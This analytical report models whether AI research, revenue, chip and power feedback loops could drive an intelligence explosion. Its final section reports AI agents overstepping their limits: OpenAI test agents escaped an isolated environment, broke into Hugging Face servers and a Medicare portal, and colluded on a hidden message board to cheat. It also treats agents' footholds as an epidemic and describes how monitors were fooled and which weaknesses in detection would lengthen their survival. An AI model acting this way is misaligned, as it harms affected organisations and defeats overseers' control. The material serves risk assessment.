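Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that a halving of this kind would halve the estimated return and could "very plausibly" block a runaway in software. Halving Forethought's earlier estimate of 1.2, with the same spread around it, cuts the chance of acceleration from 58 to 27 per cent. But Forethought had already lowered that estimate to account for researchers no longer moving on to larger hardware, so halving it may count part of the same effect twice.

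A possible reply is that algorithms favour large runs because laboratories were scaling up and had reason to look for methods that would work at the next size. If their compute were fixed, they would look for other methods. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility and call it directed technical change. They note that academic laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some work of this kind.

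Some evidence supports the reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Times in the NanoGPT speedrun fell even faster on unchanged chips. Both rates are well above the 1.5-fold a year attributed to small models. However, the speedrun also rewards faster code, which a count of operations does not capture. A method tuned to one small target may also be useless elsewhere.

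None of these measurements covers the case that matters most, a laboratory that already has enormous training runs and stops enlarging them. Forethought's notes suggest that each increase in scale opens up a new set of possible algorithms. If so, a laboratory with much larger machines could find improvements that are unavailable today, and scale dependence might raise the estimated chance of a runaway at that point. There is also no good measurement of how reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains, depends on scale.

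### When better algorithms are really better data

Analysts usually credit algorithms with any progress that compute doesn't explain. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of this progress comes from better training data. He points out that the open model Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes mainly to larger datasets aimed at the skills that tests measure. He admits that he is drawing on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

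Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

If those two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. Changing both together raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So the gains overlap a good deal when measured in compute, even though adding separate effects for data and recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores.

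The experiment is probably more informative about small models than about leading ones. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, but large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design help by making larger runs possible rather than by saving computation at a given size, and a small experiment can't detect that benefit. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data or material written by experts. Most of their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed archive.

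Whether better data is part of the loop depends on who produces it. Laboratories pay experts to write examples and build practice environments, and Millidge puts the annual revenue of two of the main suppliers at around $1 billion each. If progress depends on that work, expert labour is an outside input, but better data becomes part of the loop if AI can filter text, generate examples and build environments itself. Patel and Han report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could make many of these improvements simply by training on different datasets and comparing the results.

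Forethought's essay on data argues that data will slow a runaway without preventing it, because greater efficiency means getting the same capability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The essay acknowledges two difficulties. Once AI surpasses human experts, it can no longer improve by copying them and must construct better examples itself. AI will also understand its own inventions less well than today's methods, because a successor to the Transformer will lack the millions of pages that people have written about the Transformer.

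The essay's central claim is that these delays lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the slowdown factor grows by a third at each step, from 1.5 to 2 to about 2.7, every step takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Nobody has measured whether good data gets harder to make as AI moves further beyond human ability, so the essay's conclusion rests on a judgement.

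### Tests that laboratories could run

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but warn that this would be expensive. Cutting compute would be cheaper than adding researchers and would provide the same information about σ, which depends on the ratio of labour to compute. The table shows the share of normal research effort that would remain after such a cut if labour and compute had equal weights. The last column uses the earlier assumption about how much team output varies, and again requires the predictions to be two standard errors apart.

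| Compute given to the team | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Teams per group to distinguish 0.5 from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual amount | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | About 250 |
| A tenth of the usual amount | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 | About 3 |

A trial that halved compute would therefore be nearly useless, but one that cut it drastically could work with a handful of teams. In practice, the trial would need more teams, because judges would rate each team's discoveries rather than its effort. If e is 0.6, for example, the differences shrink and the trial needs nearly three times as many teams.

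The laboratory would also need a group with extra compute. Suppose effort falls to about a fifth when compute falls to a tenth. That result would fit both a σ of 0.5 with equal weights and a σ of one with a weight of two-thirds on compute. Giving a group ten times the usual compute would distinguish the two cases, since effort would rise 1.8-fold in the first and 4.6-fold in the second. Engineers would then have to try each team's methods in a training run much larger than any the team had the compute to do itself, to find out whether progress depends on frontier experiments.

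Such a trial could use AI labour instead of human labour. A laboratory could assign one, ten or a hundred agents to the same problem with the same compute for experiments, and repeat this on many problems. METR found that spending more on the same agent soon stops helping, and adding copies of a weak agent might fail for the same reason even with plenty of compute. The laboratory would therefore also need to give some groups more compute. If this raised their output, compute had been limiting them, and if it didn't, the agents had probably run out of ideas they could carry out.

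Researchers could use company accounts to test whether σ is above or below one, without running an experiment. As AI makes research labour cheaper, labour's share of research spending, counting the cost of running AI as labour, rises if σ is above one and falls if it is below one. With equal weights and a hundred times the labour, the share would go from half to 91 per cent at a σ of 2, and to 1 per cent at a σ of 0.5. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference looks like what a σ above one would produce, but it may only reflect staff adopting a new tool.

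The cheapest test Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers by what factor their progress would increase with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. The two inputs are complements if the product of the first two answers is less than the third, and substitutes if it is more.

However, few managers could estimate the effect of doubling the number of researchers precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights and e at one, doubling would multiply progress by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. Asking about ten times as many researchers would be better, because the predicted multiples are then 1.8 and 4.3.

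## Estimating the loops through revenue, chips and power

A better model earns more money, which its developer can spend on chips and data for the next one. The research loop leaves this out because it is defined with a fixed stock of chips. Letting the stock grow adds slower loops that run through customers, investors, chip factories and power stations.

### The three-part condition

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to cover these loops. In the notation used so far, with G for the gain of the research loop, acceleration sustains itself if:

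G + m × (t + d) + m × c × (x + i)/(1 − s) > 1

The middle term is a loop in which money buys training compute and data, which produce a better model, which earns more money. It can run even if algorithms never improve. In the last term, money buys compute for research, which speeds up algorithmic progress, which improves the model. The condition needs five elasticities that the research loop didn't:

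| Symbol | A 1 per cent rise in | Raises |
|---|---|---|
| m | Capability | Revenue or economic output |
| t | Training compute | Capability |
| d | Data | Capability |
| x | Compute for experiments | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
| i | Compute for running AI researchers | Pace of algorithmic improvement |

In the running example, c is 2, s is 0.2 and G is 0.6. Suppose t is 2, d is 0.5, x is 0.2 and i is 0.1. If m is 0.1, the two money terms are 0.25 and 0.075, and the total is 0.93. If m is 0.2, both money terms double and the total is 1.25. The research loop is the same in both cases, so whether the total exceeds 1 depends on how much more money a better model brings in.

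The condition assumes that 1 per cent more income buys 1 per cent more compute and data. If extra demand raises prices so that 1 per cent more income buys only half a per cent more, both money terms halve and the total falls from 1.25 to 0.93.

The value of m depends heavily on whether "income" means the output of the whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. Cunningham and colleagues allow either meaning and think the company version is already happening.

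### How much automation crosses the line

In this condition a laboratory can buy more chips but can't make them better. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and colleagues, also includes research on hardware and on technology in general. Each field has a diminishing-returns value, which is the reciprocal of its return to research. The values are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, so the returns are 1, 5 and 0.32. These returns are in line with the earlier estimates for language models, graphics chips and the US economy.

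Suppose AI does a share f of the research tasks in a field, so that 1 per cent more AI researchers adds f per cent to the field's research effort. In the long run, the field's efficiency rises by f per cent divided by its diminishing-returns value. As in the earlier software and hardware example, the fields' contributions add up, and the eigenvalue rule reduces to whether their sum exceeds one.

| Research done by AI | Software contribution | Hardware contribution | Sum |
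|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of hardware | 0 | 0.20/0.2 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 17 per cent of software and hardware | 0.17 | 0.17/0.2 = 0.85 | 1.02 |
| All of software | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All of software, 5 per cent of hardware | 1.00 | 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 | 1.25 |

Software alone sits exactly on the line, even with full automation, because its diminishing-returns value is one. Any help from hardware takes it across.

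Davidson and colleagues find that about 13 per cent automation everywhere is also enough. Software and hardware contribute 0.13 × 6 = 0.78, and the rest has to come through the economy. General research contributes 0.13/3.1 = 0.04 to output, and AI doing 13 per cent of ordinary production contributes another 0.13. If the extra output pays for chips, the total is 0.95. It should also pay for ordinary machinery, which produces more output. If machinery has a weight of one-third in production, this raises the economic part by half and the total to 1.04. This rough reconstruction puts the threshold between 12.5 and 13.7 per cent.

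The low thresholds depend mostly on the high return to hardware research. If that return were 2.5 instead of 5, AI would have to do 40 per cent of the research when only hardware is counted, or 29 per cent when software and hardware are counted together. Past progress in chips came during decades of shrinking transistors, and future research may not bring the same return.

Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the research that Claude "leads" can't be compared directly with these thresholds, even though the number is higher than all of them except full software automation. It covers only AI research at one company, so in this model it would contribute at most 0.26, and AI would still have to do about 15 per cent of hardware research across the chip industry. Also, f measures how much research effort rises when AI increases by 1 per cent, and leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean that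 this rise is a quarter of a per cent.

### What the threshold leaves out

The sum does not show how soon growth would speed up. If it is just above one and comes mostly from the hardware loop, the long delay in that loop means that growth might take many years to look different from ordinary growth.

The calculation also has no separate penalty for parallel work, where twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries in the same time. If the diminishing-returns values come from dividing past growth rates, they already include a constant penalty, because the return is a ratio, e/(1 − s), and the penalty lowers e. A constant penalty would slow the loop without moving the threshold, but one that got worse as automation multiplied the number of researchers would raise the threshold.

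The calculation's largest omission is bottlenecks. It assumes that f stays fixed as AI labour becomes abundant, which requires an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is below one, the tasks that people still do limit total output. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

To illustrate "sufficiently fast", suppose that only people can do a share h of tasks, that all tasks matter equally, and that people can move to whatever tasks remain. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research effort can't exceed 1/h² times its level without AI, however many AI researchers there are.

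| Tasks left to people | Ceiling on research effort |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 times |
| 10 per cent | 100 times |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 times |

Each halving of the human share quadruples the ceiling. If AI halves that share every year, the ceiling rises fourfold a year, which allows fast but steady exponential growth. The growth rate can keep rising only if the halvings come faster and faster or the human share reaches zero. With an elasticity of 0.8, each halving raises the ceiling 32-fold, so slower automation would allow the same growth. Judging whether an acceleration would last therefore requires a series of figures on how quickly the human share is shrinking, rather than a single figure such as "AI does 17 per cent of the tasks".

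### From capability to revenue

Anthropic provides the most detailed public data on whether better models earn more. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in capability gives a simple but possibly misleading estimate of m.

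Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) puts revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion, 1,368 per cent more than a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Together these imply about $0.37 billion for the first quarter of 2025, and hence a 31-fold rise in five quarters. Assume that Anthropic's models gained the 16 ECI points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8 over roughly that period. Then:

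m = ln(31)/16 = 0.21

If the response of capability to training compute is 6.5, as estimated earlier, m × t is about 1.4, so the middle term of the condition would exceed one even without any contribution from research.

The estimate is different for the industry as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. At that rate it would have risen about fourfold in five quarters, which gives an m of 0.09 and an m × t of 0.56. Part of the gap may come from customers Anthropic won from other laboratories. Winning them gives Anthropic more money for chips but leaves a rival with less, so it adds little to a loop that includes both companies.

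Both numbers mix the effect of capability with other effects. Companies take time to adopt software, so some of this year's revenue comes from models that were already good enough last year. New products and sales staff also bring in customers. Extra chips raise revenue directly by letting a company serve more people with the same model, so part of the apparent m is an effect of spending. These all raise the estimate, while price cuts lower it, because a laboratory may pass some of the value of a better model on to its customers.

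For the whole economy, m is still tiny. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If models gained only another 16 points in that time, 0.8 per cent more output would mean an m of 0.0005, and m × t would be about 0.003. The executives may be wrong, but their output forecast would have to be too low by a factor of about 300 for this loop to reach the threshold by itself.

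Value that customers keep doesn't pay for chips either. In online experiments, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI chatbots. Brynjolfsson's team estimated that the benefit to users substantially exceeds the companies' revenue, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A survey of benefits would therefore overstate the loop's link to revenue, unless companies later find a way to charge for more of those benefits.

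The company loop can be strong while the economy-wide loop is weak, as long as AI takes a growing share of existing spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year before. Their plans for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, about 0.6 per cent of world output, which Mint puts at $118 trillion. If this spending kept growing by 84 per cent a year while world output stayed the same, it would pass 10 per cent of output in less than five years. Well before then, further growth in chips would depend on AI enlarging the economy, and the relevant m would be the smaller one, for the economy-wide loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as running out of GDP.

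### Budgets that run ahead of revenue

A laboratory's budget pays for its chips, but it can mislead as a measure of the loop through revenue because it includes money from investors, who pay for what they expect models to do later. A laboratory may receive funding because people expect its next model to be good, spend it on compute, and then produce a good model. Budgets and capability would then rise together even if no improvement had earned any revenue.

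Revenue covered less than 40 per cent of costs at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, from leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified. Revenue therefore covered 38 per cent of OpenAI's costs. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Its revenue of $4.59 billion covered about 36 per cent of its costs.

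Anthropic's position then changed quickly, and by the first half of 2026 customers were paying for most of its current spending. Its revenue of $16.3 billion covered 96 per cent of costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. The net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is mostly an accounting charge, recorded because securities convertible into Anthropic's shares became more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

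Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, and at that rate the next year's commitments would use up all of it. The company expected to receive about $84.6 billion after fees from its share sale and a private placement, at the midpoint of the price range it set on 10 November.

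Investors' expectations also depend on their estimate of the loop gain. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and the company claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors who believe that the loop gain is high will provide more money, which buys more compute and speeds up progress. Fast progress then seems to confirm their belief, although the money would have produced much of it even if the loop gain were low.

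The same link can work in reverse. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four big technology companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their third-quarter results, even though Google's cloud revenue had risen by 103 per cent. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion in a year. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion. These companies now need outside money to keep expanding at this pace, and investors could withhold it even while models are still improving.

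Cunningham and colleagues ask for credible estimates of how the cost of raising money responds to capability. To produce them, researchers need changes in capability that investors didn't expect. Once a laboratory's shares trade publicly, researchers could compare the price just before and after a model turns out better or worse than forecast. They would have to exclude releases that coincide with financial news. Even then, they would be measuring how investors respond to a surprise, which may differ from what customers eventually pay.

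### Shortages of chips, buildings and power

The world's stock of AI computing capacity has so far grown much faster than the four companies' spending, at about 3.3-fold a year compared with 1.84-fold. The two figures cover different groups of buyers, and the spending figure includes buildings, but the gap suggests that cheaper computation accounts for a good part of the growth in capacity.

Suppliers are struggling to keep up. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside operators delivered data-centre capacity late, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because memory and storage cost more. When memory prices rise, growth in capital spending overstates growth in compute because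 each dollar buys less.

A lack of power can delay a data centre even after its chips have arrived, because the operator has to wait for a grid connection or generate its own electricity. Observer's account of Claude's costs includes a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which the Financial Times reported and Reuters couldn't verify. Local opposition can stop a project altogether. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of US data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition, which found at least 20 in the first three months of 2026 and $85 billion worth in three years. The $85 billion is about 12 per cent of what four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, and developers may have rebuilt some of the projects elsewhere. So far, cancellations look more like a source of delay than a limit on construction.

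### A cap on deployment or a lower gain

A shortage of chips can limit what a laboratory can deploy without weakening the feedback in its research. Burtsev models this with physical headroom, the compute that available infrastructure supports divided by the compute that a given capability requires. He measures headroom when software alone would have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he sets as a point on the model's capability scale. A second, higher point represents superintelligence and requires 100 times as much compute. He assumes that effective physical compute grows by about 28 per cent a year.

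The table applies these assumptions to his scenario in which the loop gain is only slightly above one for a while. Without physical limits, the two points are nearly 12 years apart.

| Headroom at the software date for AGI | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | About 4 years |
| 0.75 | About 1 year | About 8 years |

The reproduction number at any given capability is the same in every row. With a headroom of 0.75, the laboratory has designs that it lacks the hardware to use, and it would quickly make the delayed progress if it got enough new hardware. An observer could mistake this kind of slowdown for a weakening of the loop.

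Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and his physical growth rate of 28 per cent a year is far below the current one, with the chip stock now growing 3.3-fold a year. A hundredfold increase takes about 18 years at his rate but less than four at the current rate. Whether the cap matters depends mostly on how long the current rate can last.

A shortage often does both things at once. The money loops weaken when a laboratory can't serve the customers that a better model attracts, because more capability then earns little extra revenue. Google says it has more demand for its data centres than it can meet, according to Business Standard. It could still raise prices or give its scarce chips to the customers who pay most, so m would fall without reaching zero. The research loop also weakens if the missing chips would have run experiments or AI researchers.

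The remedy also depends on which kind of limit applies. A temporary freeze on new data centres would delay deployment but leave the feedback intact, so it could resume when the freeze ended. A rise in chip prices would reduce the money terms in the condition for as long as it lasted.

### Factories that build factories

The physical limits would loosen if AI could direct factories and robots that build more factories, robots and chips. Suppose machines did all the work of production, including mining, construction and repair. A 1 per cent increase in machines would then produce 1 per cent more output, enough to build 1 per cent more machines. This loop by itself would have a gain of exactly 1, like fully automated software research in the earlier table, and any improvement in the machines would raise the gain above 1.

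The threshold gives very little information here, because the speed can vary enormously. The table shows what happens if a tenth of the machines wear out every year and the rest use part of their capacity to build replacements and additional machines.

| New machines built per year, as a share of the stock | Reproduction number | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 1.5 | 14 years |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 1.7 years |
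| 100 per cent | 10 | 9 months |

The loops in all three rows run away as an epidemic does, but only the last two would look sudden. The first column is an assumption, because no existing factory builds a complete copy of itself. An estimate based only on a robot's assembly time would be much too fast, because it would leave out the chip plants, mines and power stations that the robot depends on. If people still had to make even one essential part, the rate at which they made it would limit the whole loop.

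Published models can give dates only by making further assumptions. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues reach a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the simple sum, software contributes 1.00 and hardware 0.25, so the result doesn't require self-copying factories. But it depends on the hardware return staying at 5 when research moves much faster, and on chip plants turning new designs into working machines quickly enough to matter within those six years.

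## Measuring detection and human response as brakes

The loops discussed so far run on labour, chips and money that their owners chose to put in. AI agents could also start a loop by taking computers or money, or copying themselves, without permission and using what they gain to take more. Whether that loop grows depends largely on how quickly people find and remove the agents. People can also slow the authorised research loop by pausing training or restricting what models may do.

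### The reproduction number of unauthorised agents

Call each machine or account that an agent controls without permission a foothold. Then:

reproduction number = new footholds per foothold per day × mean survival in days

Suppose each foothold produces 0.2 new ones a day, or one every five days. If footholds survive for four days on average, each produces 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 others and the population dies out. By the amplifier formula, one initial foothold leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total, including itself. If footholds survive for six days, each produces 1.2 others and the population grows. With a constant chance of removal each day, the growth rate is the rate of gain minus the rate of loss:

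0.2 − 1/6 = 0.033 per day

At that rate the number of footholds doubles about every three weeks. If neither term changed for a year, one foothold would become about 190,000 on average.

As in an epidemic, this growth is exponential, because the rate stays at 3.3 per cent a day however many footholds there are. The rate would rise only if agents got better at gaining or keeping footholds as their numbers grew, for example by training a better model on stolen computers. It would fall if they started to run out of poorly protected machines.

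The mean survival time can be very different from the typical one. If nine footholds in ten last one day and the tenth lasts 51 days, the mean is six days and the reproduction number is still 1.2. The reproduction number then depends mostly on the few footholds that people overlook.

The timing of removals also affects how fast the population grows. If every foothold lasted exactly six days, the reproduction number would be the same, but the population would double in about 11 days instead of 21, because new footholds would appear an average of three days after the one that created them, rather than six.

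Chance also matters while there are few footholds. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a constant daily chance of removal, a single foothold and all its descendants die out five times in six. A year without an outbreak is therefore weak evidence that the reproduction number is below one.

The formula treats footholds as independent, but one discovery can lead people to search for the rest. Suppose each foothold has a 2 per cent chance a day of setting off an alert, and any alert leads to the removal of all of them. A single foothold would last 50 days on average. With 20 footholds, the chance of an alert is 33 per cent a day, and the whole group would last about three days. This is a balancing loop, because a larger group tends to be removed sooner, but it works only if people act on the alert.

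### How often agents gain a foothold

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the first term indirectly for several years. Its tests divide replication into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. *RepliBench*, the paper that introduced these tests, covered five models and 86 tasks. The models passed many of the individual tasks, but none posed a credible threat of self-replication.

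Scores have risen since. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses 11 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access. UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected.

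An invented example shows how the chance of success at each step compounds over a sequence. If an agent needs four steps to gain a foothold and has a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. At one and a half attempts a day, it would gain about 0.2 footholds a day, the rate used above. If its chance at each step rose to 90 per cent, it would complete all four 66 per cent of the time and gain about one foothold a day. People would then have to remove footholds within a day on average, rather than within five, to keep the reproduction number below one.

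The calculation also depends on how many attempts an agent would make in a day and how often a failed attempt would alert someone. The tests don't measure either number, and nobody knows them. UK AISI says that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but that one that can do them all might still fail.

Agents need an income if they pay for computers rather than steal access to them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video about METR's findings, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs, but that is a small sample. A model that succeeded half the time would still fail all four runs in one case out of 16.

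In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. The attack shows that the 2025 tests are out of date as a guide to how well agents gain access. It doesn't provide a rate of replication, because running a copy of a leading model on a server also takes the model's weights and enough suitable chips.

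### How long a foothold lasts

Evidence on survival comes mainly from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR had access to internal models and private information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed whether agents there could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. In a later summary, METR added that agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

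Both of those findings apply once people are looking. For the time before that, the best figure is one expert's judgement. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing its monitoring by playing a hostile model. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated that the company would catch such a model within a few days, or at most weeks. At 0.2 new footholds a day, three days of survival gives a reproduction number of 0.6 and two weeks gives 2.8, so the number could be below or above one. The estimate also applies only inside a company that monitors its agents, and many computers elsewhere are unmonitored.

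The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. The most advanced models needed to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read that reasoning just as it could have read the researcher's notes. Survival times could lengthen considerably if later models managed without written reasoning.

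METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It acknowledged weaknesses in this first round. Companies could withdraw at any point without an announcement and remove private information before publication. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

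In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

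### Detection and response in 2026

The Hugging Face attack began as a test of how well models could attack software, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to suspicious activity inside its own network. The next day OpenAI connected this activity to the attack and began containment. By 23 July it had shut down the family of models mainly responsible, apart from one version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

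OpenAI took 12 days to go from the agents' first internet access on 8 July to containment, but it had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July staff took an internal service offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator rights over it. Tests resumed on 7 July, one day before agents got out again. The response took 23 days counting from the June alert, and about eight weeks counting from late May.

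So a quick first alert doesn't guarantee that the agents survive only briefly, and any measurement has to run until someone removes their access. Stopping the measurement then can still be too early. On 19 July, agents using a different model found access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions. These figures don't show a reproduction number above one, because the agents were separate test runs that OpenAI had started, and they joined an activity already under way rather than creating one another. To measure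 that kind of spread, investigators would need to know how many other agents each participant drew in, which they might be able to estimate from the messages.

The agents also had a narrower aim than the resource loop assumes. OpenAI attributes their actions to attempts to complete the test. METR, summarising its work up to June, said it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that takes resources to finish a task may have no reason to take more once it has finished, but it can do a lot of damage first, and a long enough task would give it a reason to keep its access.

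Detection took much longer in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the later dates:

- By 12 August, OpenAI had recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
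- On 11 September, the agency's security team found the email in a daily check of its inbox.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

The portal went offline 88 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI told the agency. The weakness remained for all 88 days, and another agent could have used it. The first agent's foothold may have lasted only hours rather than 88 days, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access.

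UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, during a test in which UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The activity began on 25 July. Security staff received an alert on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

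| Case | Unauthorised activity began | Time to the detection that led to a response | Time from detection to first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI's response) | 8 July | 11 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 34 days |
| UK AISI test | 25 July | 3 days | 1 hour |

Containment was fastest where the organisation running the agents could also switch them off. It was slowest where one organisation had the evidence and another controlled the affected system. This pattern is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish it.

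The cases are also a biased sample, because an incident that nobody has detected can't appear in the table. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. If OpenAI published the dates of each act and its discovery, outsiders could see how detection times vary across many more cases, although the longest delays would still be missing.

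### Pausing authorised research

OpenAI also slowed its research in response to these incidents. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. In August it paused the training of its most capable models for two weeks. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards. Smaller runs continued so that the company could test its new safeguards.

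The next pause followed an incident that OpenAI spotted on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. Models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

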